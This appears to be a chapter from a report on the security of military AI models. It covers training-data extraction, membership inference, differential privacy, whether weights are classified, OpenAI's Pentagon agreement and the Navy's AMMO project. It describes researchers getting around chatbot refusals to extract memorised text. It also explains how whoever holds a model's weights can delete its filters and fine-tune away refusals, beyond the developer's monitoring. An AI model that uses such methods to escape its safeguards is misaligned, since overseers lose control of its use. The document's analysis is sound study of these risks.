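Checking candidates by hand kept these numbers low. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the check on nine models whose training data are public. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia (a token is a word or part of a word), generated a billion tokens, and searched the training data for matching runs of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. Between 0.2 and 1.4 per cent of the output was training text, and each model yielded hundreds of thousands to millions of different passages. When they generated 500 times as much text from one model, they recovered more than 30 million.

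The same test on ChatGPT found almost no training text, which made it look about 50 times more private than any earlier model. The team then found a kind of prompt that stopped the model from answering like a chatbot, and training text appeared 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200 in fees. The first result reflected how OpenAI had trained the chatbot to answer, but the memorised text was still in the weights. An official who had cleared a similar model for release based on the first test would have been wrong.

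Average rates also hide large differences between documents. Earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorise run from 0.1 to 10 per cent, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal paper. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured 200 individual books in 14 models whose developers publish the weights. They moved a window of 100 tokens along each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

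p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the model's probability for one correct token, given everything before it. Even if every token had a 90 per cent chance, the whole 50-token passage would have a chance of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1 per cent. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of the passages on average, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter book, it produced an almost perfect copy. It had memorised less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. A model could therefore have memorised little of a collection of intelligence reports on average and still have memorised the one report that names an informant.

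Repetition partly explains why models reproduce passages from their training data. In an experiment in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the model Comma correctly continued 0.9 per cent of passages that had occurred once in its training data and 48.5 per cent of those that had occurred ten times or more. However, the second group contained only 26 passages, and for another model, OLMo 3, the rate rose only from 0.2 to 2.8 per cent. Intelligence archives are repetitive because a striking sentence from one source may reappear in a daily summary, a weekly summary and several briefings. Engineers can delete exact duplicates before training, but reworded versions are harder to find.

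Commercial services add safeguards against copying, and these only partly work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four services in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best run on the first Harry Potter book recovered this much of the text:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around refusals? |
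|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each service, so the table does not rank the models by risk. Most of their runs on other books recovered 10 per cent or less, and newer models have since replaced all four. The result still matters for stolen weights, because a thief can run the model on private computers without the company's filters.

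### Telling memory from a good guess

If a model trained on Secret reports is prompted and names the town where an enemy regiment is based, it may have memorised a report or combined public facts into a likely answer. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that only a comparison with similar text from outside the training data can distinguish the two. They gave OLMo 2 32B passages from Wikipedia articles and asked for the next ten tokens. It completed 7.5 per cent of passages from its training data exactly, but also 1.8 per cent of comparable passages from articles written after training. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary prediction.

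Their test turns this comparison into a number. The examiner collects N control passages that match the suspect passage in source, format and length but were certainly not in the training data. The model's probability for a passage is its score. The examiner then calculates:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect passage) / (N + 1)

If 99 controls all score lower, p is 1/100, and the examiner can claim memorisation with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. For a model trained on intelligence reports, suitable controls might be reports of the same type written after training ended.

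A high p does not rule out memorisation, because the model may have stored the passage in a way that the examiner's prompts do not bring out. The researchers also found that a passage can be memorised and still be almost impossible to extract. For one book in Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage counted as memorised at a probability of only about 10⁻²⁷, too low for anyone to expect to see the model produce it by chance.

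That limit protects the passage from someone who can only prompt the model for text. But an enemy with the weights could write 500 candidate sentences, each naming a different town, and calculate the probability the model assigns to each. If one town scored far above comparable controls, the enemy would have a strong lead without getting the model to print the sentence. This works only for secrets the enemy can nearly guess, but a location, a date or a name from a known list is often guessable in this way.

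### Recovering images from a recogniser

Most of these experiments concern text, while much military machine learning concerns images. A launcher recogniser returns a label and a score, so nobody can prompt it to continue a photograph. An older approach, model inversion, starts with a meaningless image and adjusts its pixels until the model gives a high score for a chosen label. Carlini and colleagues note that doing this to a face-recognition model might produce a fuzzy picture of a person it recognises. Doing it to the launcher recogniser would produce a blurred composite of what the model treats as a launcher, which reveals less than any actual photograph.

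Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered real training images from the weights of small classifiers. One of their networks sorted tiny colour pictures into vehicles and animals after training on 500 images. They relied on a mathematical result about certain networks that engineers train for a long time. The weights θ of such a network settle close to a sum with one term for each training image:

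θ ≈ Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), ∇f(xᵢ) describes how the network's output for that image would change if each weight changed slightly, and λᵢ is the image's share in the total. An attacker who has the network's weights θ can start with random images and shares and adjust them until the sum matches θ. Some of the adjusted images then closely resemble training images. The method can recover only images with a share above zero, which are those near the border between the two classes.

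The networks in this experiment were far simpler than a modern recogniser, and the pictures were only 32 pixels wide. The recogniser's weights are also too small to hold the whole collection in detail. Five thousand photographs of five megabytes each take up 25 gigabytes, while the weights take up about five megabytes, or one kilobyte per photograph. But the weights might hold something close to a few unusual pictures, and a fine-tuning set of a few thousand photographs is closer to the conditions of the experiment than the millions of public images that engineers use in the first stage of training.

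### Confirming that a record was used

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the record, but learning that it was used in training can still reveal a secret. Suppose an army suspects that the enemy has broken one of its codes. If it obtained a model that the enemy had trained on intercepted messages, it could test the model using the original text of its own messages. A positive result would confirm the suspicion, and the army could then change the code and cut off the enemy's source.

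*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) outlines the method, which Shokri and colleagues introduced. The attacker trains several imitation models, some with the record and some without it, learns how their outputs differ, and then checks which group the target model resembles. One of the strongest versions, LiRA, calculates how much more likely the target model's score is if the record was in the training data than if it was not.

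Membership inference tests perform poorly on single records in large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried them on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and found them barely better than guessing in most settings. They attributed this mainly to training on huge collections with few passes over each document, and to the blurred boundary between training text and other text, since documents often overlap. Some earlier successes came from flawed experiments in which the training documents were older than the others, so a test could pick them out by date.

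In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) then ran LiRA at a much larger scale, on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. The attack worked only weakly, with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that a record from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

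*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that membership inference works on large language models when the attacker combines the weak evidence from many paragraphs or documents. This approach suits the army with the suspect code, which can test a month of messages from one radio network instead of a single message.

The weak results for single records probably do not carry over to a small military model either. Duan and colleagues attribute the failures partly to training on large collections with few passes over the data, whereas a recogniser is often fine-tuned with many passes over only several thousand photographs. An attacker would still have to train imitation models on similar data, which may be difficult if the original photographs came from a secret sensor.

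### What a working copy shows

An enemy that captures an image-recognition model can learn a secret from it without recovering any of the training photographs. It can film one of its own launchers from a drone's viewpoint, run the frames through the model and record the scores. By repeating this with different camouflage nets, at different angles and at dusk, it can work out when the model fails to recognise the launcher. The military that built the model may have measured the same detection rates and classified them as Secret.

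If the model has a label for a launcher that has never been shown in public, the launcher's owner learns that someone has photographed it. Engineers can replace the names with numbers, but the owner can match each number to a vehicle by running the model on images of its own equipment. The image size and the number of colour or infrared bands that the model accepts also suggest what kind of camera the drone carries.

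A language model trained to assess intelligence could give away its owner's methods in a similar way. An enemy could write two versions of an invented report, one with extra fuel deliveries and one without, and see which version makes the model predict an attack. With enough pairs, the enemy would learn which signs the owner watches for and could fake or hide them.

No training method can hide a capability from someone who can run the model freely, because using the model reveals the skill that engineers trained into it. Methods that protect training data do not prevent this.

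### Differential privacy

The strictest of those methods is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect a trained model. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

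The inequality must hold whichever set contains the extra record, so adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0 the record has no effect on these probabilities, apart from δ. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 7.4 at ε = 2.

If δ is negligible, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a record was in the training data by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 2, an attacker who thought there was a 1 per cent chance that a message was in the training data could become at most about 7 per cent sure. One who started at 50 per cent could reach 88 per cent. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve less.

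Engineers normally obtain the guarantee by changing the training steps. In ordinary training, the program calculates one adjustment to the weights from a batch of examples. In the private version, it calculates a separate adjustment for each example, shrinks any that exceeds a fixed size so that no single example can have a large effect, and adds random noise to the total before changing the weights. Each step uses up some of the allowed ε, and an accounting program calculates the total for the whole run.

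*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 1 billion weights that Google trained using this method throughout. The paper reports ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, counting each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, checked whether it produced the next 50, and detected no memorisation. Google's earlier Gemma models, trained without the method, all showed some.

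This reduced the model's performance. The table compares its percentage scores on four standard tests with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, the older model used in the first extraction experiment.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, same size | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
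| Easier school science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Everyday physical sense (PIQA) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the private model, puts it about five years behind ordinary ones. The loss is greatest on general knowledge, which makes sense because many facts appear in few documents and the method is designed to weaken the effect of any one document. An armed force could partly make up for this by retrieving facts from a separate store.

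The method also needs a lot of data. VaultGemma's engineers used about 518,000 sequences in each training step, so the noise was small compared with the combined signal. A launcher project with 5,000 photographs could use at most about a hundredth as many examples per step, so the same amount of noise would have about 100 times the effect on the average adjustment. The project could choose a weaker guarantee or accept lower accuracy.

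It could also start from an ordinary public model and apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that this leaves the pretraining data unprotected, but that matters less when pretraining used only public pictures and the classified data is added during fine-tuning.

### Secrets spread over many records

The guarantee covers one record at a time. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not contain a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that many sequences mention. If 200 Secret reports mention the same underground depot, removing any one of them makes little difference to the model, which may still learn where the depot is.

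The guarantee weakens quickly as copies accumulate, because the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε) for a group of k records. Some documents appeared as many as seven times in VaultGemma's training data. With ε = 2, the factor for seven copies of a sequence is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is too large to be a useful limit.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested whether VaultGemma had memorized repeated text. They used about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly on the first attempt, compared with 10.9 per cent for an ordinary Google model with 2 billion weights and 10.7 per cent for a Meta model of VaultGemma's size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8 per cent. Google has not released the training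 data, so the researchers could not confirm that it included these passages. They also had no matched control passages, so some of the completions may have been good guesses. The result does not contradict Google's guarantee, which never covered repeated text.

Engineers can define a record more broadly, for example as every report from one informant or every photograph from one flight. The guarantee then limits what the model reveals about that informant or flight. But this leaves fewer records, and an archive with 50 informants may be too small to train a useful model under a strict guarantee. Even a broad definition does not protect a property that all the records share. If every launcher photograph is unusually sharp because of one secret camera, the sharpness affects training no matter which flight the engineers leave out.

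### Whether the weights are classified

If engineers train a model on Secret data, an official has to decide whether the weights are Secret too. Under a notice the Information Security Oversight Office issued on 30 March 2026 (ISOO, 2026), agency staff may not enter classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment without the right accreditation. The notice distinguishes open systems, which may adapt to what users enter, from closed ones, whose behaviour stays fixed until developers change it. A recogniser with frozen weights would be a closed system, but that does not determine whether weights trained on Secret photographs are themselves Secret, and the notice contains no rule on this.

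No known official public guidance settles whether the weights of a model trained on classified data are themselves classified. The Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the intelligence agencies or allied governments may have their own rules, and some of those may be secret. The argument in the United States therefore depends on whether weights count as derivative material under the general rules.

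One view is that a model's weights always inherit the classification of the training data. The weights are calculated from the classified records, and the experiments on books show that models can reproduce some of their training text almost word for word. A translation of a Secret report is Secret even though none of the original words remain, and weights could be seen as a translation into numbers. Amaya and McDonald (2025), who work for the American contractor ECS, argue in *Securing Sensitive AI* that models trained on sensitive data inherit its classification and should keep it in all but rare cases.

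Copyright law offers a partial parallel. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court ruled, in a case between the music-rights society GEMA and OpenAI, that memorised works inside a model can themselves be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues argue that under American law, too, a model might count as a copy of a memorised book even if nobody has a practical way to extract the text. Neither the ruling nor the argument binds officials who classify information, but under both, stored content can matter before anyone has recovered it.

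The practical case for inheritance is that failing to extract a secret from a model's weights does not show that the secret isn't there. The ChatGPT experiment showed how quickly a new method can overturn a reassuring result. An enemy that obtains the weights can keep them for years and try each new method as it appears.

Giving a model the same classification as its training data may even be too lenient. A post on a Canisius University blog gives the example of a model trained on troop reports, sensor readings and technical documents about the sensor. The model might combine them into a conclusion that warrants a higher classification than any of them, and nobody could review every answer it might give. This is the compilation problem again, but the combining happens during training.

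The opposing argument is that officials classify information because its disclosure would cause damage they can identify, and that model weights vary greatly in what they disclose. The Pentagon already judges hardware by what each item reveals. If a model automatically inherited the highest classification in its training data, one Top Secret photograph accidentally included in a training set of a million would make an image recogniser Top Secret, even if the photograph's influence on the weights were too small to detect. Applied widely, the rule would add to the over-classification that Pentagon leaders are trying to reduce.

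The experiments on books also support this argument, since the same model had memorised nearly all of one novel and almost none of another. Google denies that a model holds a copy of its training data, but says it can sometimes generate such data. Judging each model individually can also be the stricter approach. A recogniser trained on public pictures inherits no classification from them, but an official may still need to keep its performance against camouflage secret.

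The two sides disagree mainly about who has the burden of proof, and the better answer probably depends on the type of model. For a large language model trained on thousands of intelligence reports, the safer rule is that the model inherits the classification of its training data. Such a model can produce an unlimited range of text, researchers have repeatedly recovered training text from similar models, and nobody can list every secret it might contain. If the Pentagon carries out its reported plan to train commercial models on classified data, it should treat the resulting weights as at least as sensitive as the most sensitive reports used.

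An official's task is easier with a small recogniser. Amaya and McDonald would allow an agency to lower a model's classification if it identifies exactly what makes the data sensitive, shows with technical evidence that the model does not reveal it, has experts attack the model, and keeps monitoring the model afterwards. Their company sells this kind of assessment, but the conditions are reasonable.

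In the launcher example, the sensitive elements are the photographs' sharpness and angle. Engineers could reduce the photographs to the coarse resolution of the drone's camera and discard those taken from revealing angles. If an official agreed that the remaining pictures were unclassified, and the engineers trained only on those, the weights could not disclose how sharp the originals were and would inherit no classification from the photographs. The official would still have to consider what the enemy could learn by running the recogniser on its own launchers.

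## The OpenAI contract that keeps its models off devices

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, describes a "cloud-only deployment". It rules out edge devices because on them "there could be a possibility of usage for autonomous lethal weapons". It does not mention stolen weights or leaked training data, which are other reasons to keep a model in a data centre.

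### The published terms

OpenAI says it will not support three uses: mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. To enforce these limits, it relies partly on cloud hosting and partly on what it calls its safety stack, the software and training that restrict what its models will do, which it runs itself. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also to work alongside government staff, and the contract adds legal limits.

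The contract language that OpenAI published prohibits less than the company's list of forbidden uses. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control. The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, along with testing and, for some types, senior officials' approval. A weapon that met those conditions might well satisfy the published clause too.

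OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so relaxing them later would not loosen the contract's limits. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out that outsiders cannot assess this claim without the full agreement. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she also argues that limits written as references to existing law leave the government to interpret them. Anthropic had wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself.

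The companies' slogans differ in a similar way. Anthropic asked for human oversight of autonomous weapons, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "human responsibility for the use of force". The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* points out that an armed force can assign responsibility after a weapon has fired.

On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI announced additional language against domestic surveillance. It also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. The additions did not change the weapons clause.

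The contract language that OpenAI quoted does not include the cloud-only term. The company lists the term as part of the agreement, and refers elsewhere to the "cloud deployment surface covered in our contract". The contract may forbid use on devices outright, or it may only describe the service the Pentagon bought. If it only describes the service, the two sides would be free to add a version for vehicles later.

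### Control from the centre

In a typical commercial service, a smaller program called a classifier first checks each user's request for forbidden content. If it finds nothing wrong, the model answers, and a second classifier may check the answer. The server can block a request, record it or send it to a human reviewer. OpenAI has not published the design of its classified system, but it says it can run and update classifiers there and so verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits.

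Every request passes through the same servers, so one change affects all users. If OpenAI's staff found that officers could get a forbidden answer by rewording a question, they could retrain the classifier and would have to replace it only once. In principle, the company could also end the service.

A model on a drone has to work when the drone has no connection, so the weights and any filters must be on board. Whoever holds the drone can delete the filters, which are separate from the model, and can fine-tune the model on examples of obedient answers to remove much of its tendency to refuse. The developer sees the requests only if the drone sends them back. Replacing a faulty version means reaching every drone, including any that have crashed behind enemy lines.

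OpenAI's promise depends on its own software and people operating inside the classified network, because central hosting alone does not give a developer control. Claude also ran in data centres, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not monitor its use or change the model there.

| | OpenAI's arrangement, as it describes it | Claude in a data centre | A copy on a vehicle |
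|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see how people use the model | OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff, to an unpublished extent | The Pentagon and its contractors | Whoever holds the vehicle |
| How safeguards change | OpenAI updates them on the servers | The Pentagon installs a new model | Technicians update each vehicle |
| Who can withdraw the model | OpenAI, in principle, and the Pentagon | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, from vehicles it can still reach |

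The same architecture also protects secrets, as any classified data centre does. An enemy that captures a vehicle does not get OpenAI's weights, and the Pentagon's prompts stay on a network accredited to hold them.

Monitoring requires someone to read what officers ask. A question about tomorrow's air strike may be Secret, so an OpenAI employee who reviews it needs a clearance and a need to know about that strike. OpenAI's arrangement gives its staff access that a military concerned only with secrecy would refuse, which increases the number of people who could leak what they see.

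### A weapon at the other end of the network

A model can control a weapon without running on it. A drone could send camera frames by radio to a relay and on to a data centre. A program there would use a model to select a vehicle to attack, convert the selection into coordinates and send them back. If no person checked the selection, this would be an autonomous weapon whose most important decision was made in the cloud.

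According to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, which relies on one unnamed source, Anthropic turned down a cloud-only compromise suggested during negotiations. The Pentagon would have promised to keep the company's models out of weapons, so they could analyse intelligence before an operation but would make no decisions to kill. Anthropic refused because it thought the boundary between cloud and edge had become "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can now be linked in mesh networks, in which each machine relays signals for the others, and these networks can include cloud data centres. The company expected the military to keep drones connected to the most powerful models whenever it could, because a better connection makes a drone more capable.

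The Pentagon's own cloud programme partly aims to move computing closer to the fighting, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya's summary of the same article. Computers at a forward base are hard to classify as either cloud or edge. The source told The Atlantic that if a model made battlefield decisions, keeping it on a server in Virginia would ethically be "a distinction without much difference".

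The compromise also did not address Anthropic's main technical worry, which was that Claude could not conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Keeping a model on remote servers does not stop it from mistaking a bus for a missile launcher. According to The Atlantic's source, however, the talks finally collapsed over the Pentagon's wish to analyse bulk data on Americans, not over weapons.

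OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, so a cloud service cannot power them. The company has not published its reasoning, but there is a good physical argument for this. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second, so it moves 56 metres if a picture takes two seconds to reach a data centre, pass through a large model and return as a command. An enemy can also jam the radio link. Steering in the last seconds before impact therefore has to happen on board, and a drone that must keep fighting without a link has to carry all its software.

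Cloud hosting makes it impractical for a model to steer a weapon, but the same argument applies less well to choosing a target. A cloud-hosted model could pick a parked launcher from a satellite image minutes before the attack, and a small program on the drone could carry out the strike. OpenAI is therefore too confident when it says that cloud hosting rules out autonomous weapons.

OpenAI's other safeguards have to cover that second kind, which would be hard for a classifier to recognise because it has only the text of the request and the answer. A request to rank five vehicles by threat looks the same whether an officer will review the ranking or a program will pass it straight to a drone. Cleared staff might notice other signs, such as hundreds of requests arriving at machine speed with coordinates attached, or might know how a system was built from working alongside its users. Protection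 against this use therefore depends more on those staff than on where the model runs.

In a memo to his staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the safety layer that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He wrote the memo on the day Anthropic lost its government business to a competitor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's order quotes the memo only through a press account.

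### When a filter blocks a lawful request

Tillipman considers the safety stack potentially the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because software can stop a forbidden use as it happens. If a company sues, a court usually takes months or years to rule. Ending the contract is a blunt remedy that comes after the Pentagon has already used the model in the way the company objected to, and it may not work. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had ordered the military to stop using it.

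The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it has full control over its safety software. Nothing published settles which prevails if OpenAI's classifier blocks a lawful use. A January 2026 memo from Hegseth suggests that the Pentagon would put its right to use the system first. In it, he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman reads as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

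OpenAI's arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the government's case against Anthropic, which at first rested on the fear that Anthropic could interfere with its model after delivery. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. In July a government lawyer argued before Judge Lin that each new model was an opportunity for a company to add a hidden guardrail, as Parloff (2026) reported in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. A classifier that OpenAI runs and updates is also a guardrail. OpenAI can change it without delivering a new model, and it could block a request during an operation.

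The Pentagon may have accepted the classifier because OpenAI disclosed it, or because the contract leaves the government to interpret the limits. It may also have kept the power to override the classifier, though neither side has mentioned one. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", according to Tillipman. He hoped the government would put up with OpenAI's safety stack, even if it was annoying, because the models were good. The government would have less reason to do so if a rival offered an equally good model with fewer restrictions.

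### The papers released in September 2026

The fullest documentary evidence comes from a lawsuit for government records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They cover agreements worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon made with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, and later amendments to them.

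The papers confirm part of OpenAI's account. An amendment dated 27 February provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations. The government redacted all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which could contain OpenAI's right to monitor use, the cloud-only term, both or neither. The Intercept's reporting on the papers quotes no clause that keeps the models off devices.

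Under the earlier agreements, the Pentagon could give all four companies data sets for testing models on military tasks, and briefings on missions and threats to guide development. The contracts also mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' supposed limits. The phrase "autonomous systems" is weak evidence on its own, since it can include unarmed vehicles.

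One document is in dispute. It is a version of an OpenAI contract amendment numbered P00003, and it defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". Refusals are part of the safety stack, so a model that seldom refused would leave more of the work to the classifiers. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* sets out the conflicting accounts:

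- OpenAI says the document was an early Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it.
- A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and then said it was not the final one.
- A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received were marked as drafts. A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government signed a version of P00003 on 6 February, but it doesn't show whether that version included the phrase. The Pentagon promised to send the correct document but gave no date. The text under the same heading is redacted in the 27 February amendment.

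The papers therefore show that the Pentagon probably asked for a model that rarely refused, but not that OpenAI agreed. Even if it did, a lower refusal rate would not necessarily contradict its public statement that it does not supply models with "guardrails off", because a model can answer ordinary military questions and still refuse others.

### Whether other suppliers accept the same limit

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but there is no public evidence that another company accepted them. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that, before the deal, the Pentagon was pressing four leading laboratories to allow all lawful uses of their models, including in weapons development.

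Google and xAI later agreed to put their models on classified networks. The papers released so far for those two companies contain no "System Oversight" section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, which may include one. It is unknown whether Google, xAI or the other firms in the May 2026 agreements bar the Pentagon from running their models on devices.

Those firms include Microsoft, which has long sold access to OpenAI's models through its cloud. TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon used the models this way even while OpenAI's rules banned military use, because Microsoft's service had different policies. If the Pentagon obtains an OpenAI model through Microsoft, the terms of that sale, which are also not public, may matter more than OpenAI's agreement.

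A cloud-only promise would be hard to enforce for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. NVIDIA publishes some of its models this way, and Reflection, a start-up also in the May agreements, has said it will do the same. The Pentagon can copy such a model to a vehicle without asking the developer, because requests to the model don't have to pass through the developer's servers. A licence could forbid such copying, but the developer would be unlikely to learn of a breach on a classified system.

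In August 2025 OpenAI also released two open-weight models, the smaller of which can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The cloud-only term covers the models OpenAI supplies under its agreement, and the published terms do not mention the two open-weight models, which anyone can download.

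## Navy mine-hunting drones, where the model must travel

An underwater mine-hunting drone cannot use a model in a data centre, because seawater blocks most radio signals within metres and sound carries data too slowly. The US Navy therefore puts the recognition model on the drone, so an enemy could obtain the model if the drone is lost. The Navy also has to keep replacing the model as the drones meet new seabeds and new mines. A project called AMMO has sped up this replacement. It is one of the few American cases in which the public can follow a military model from the training computer to the vehicle and back.

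### Project AMMO

The Navy used machine learning to find mines before AMMO began, but its models adapted slowly. A model trained over flat sand may mistake rocks, debris or fish traps for mines elsewhere. *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a Navy SBIR call for research proposals, attributes these errors to algorithms designed for uniform seabeds with little marine life, which perform worse in cluttered coastal water.

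In May 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies for tools to retrain the Navy's models quickly, according to Fiddler AI, one of the firms it chose. Fiddler and the other four firms, Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Latent AI and Weights & Biases, supply tools for training, checking and delivering models. The recognition models come from developers such as Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to Edwards in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*. Documents expand the project's acronym, AMMO, in at least four ways, including "Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations" (Domino) and "Advanced Machine Learning Model Operations" (a Navy notice copied by OrangeSlices AI).

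Marine Corps Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the time needed to get an updated model onto the drones had fallen from six months to less than a week. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* gives the new time as six days, and also claims that retraining fell from 12 months to six days. DIU reported a 97 per cent cut at an exercise in autumn 2023. A drop from six months to six days is also about 97 per cent, so these figures may all describe the same exercise.

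These figures come from the project's managers and a supplier, and no independent test has been published. They measure only speed, and a model that arrives in six days may still miss mines. Alex Campbell of DIU told Bloomberg that the technology had halved the time needed to search the sea floor and that missions used 10 fewer sailors and were two days shorter. He gave no detection rates, which the Navy would have good reason to classify.

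The project has moved from prototype to regular purchasing. Domino won a $16.5 million award in April 2025, and Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that the work was expanding beyond mines. A year later the Navy gave the company a 12-month contract worth $16.6 million, with options that could raise its value to $99.7 million by April 2031. The Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026) describes the purchase only as "machine learning" for systems across the department and does not mention AMMO or mines.

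Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026), a Reuters report, links the work to AMMO and to Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Describing a hypothetical case, Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year". The Navy did not immediately comment. There is no public evidence that a model updated through AMMO has found a mine in the strait.

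### One update cycle

The Navy has not published a full description of the cycle, but the accounts of officials and suppliers fit the usual practice in machine learning. The cycle starts with a survey, in which a drone travels in parallel lines a few metres above the seabed, sends sound pulses to both sides and records the echoes. A mine on the bottom shows up as a bright echo with a dark patch behind it, where the mine has blocked the sound. The model on board marks objects that look like mines, and sailors review the images.

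After the survey, the crew recovers the drone and copies off its full recordings. Commander Eli Ford, who helps run the Navy's underwater bomb-disposal programme, said that when the drones came back, the Navy had to update their software "based on what they just learned". The drones came back with new recordings, but their models' weights had not changed.

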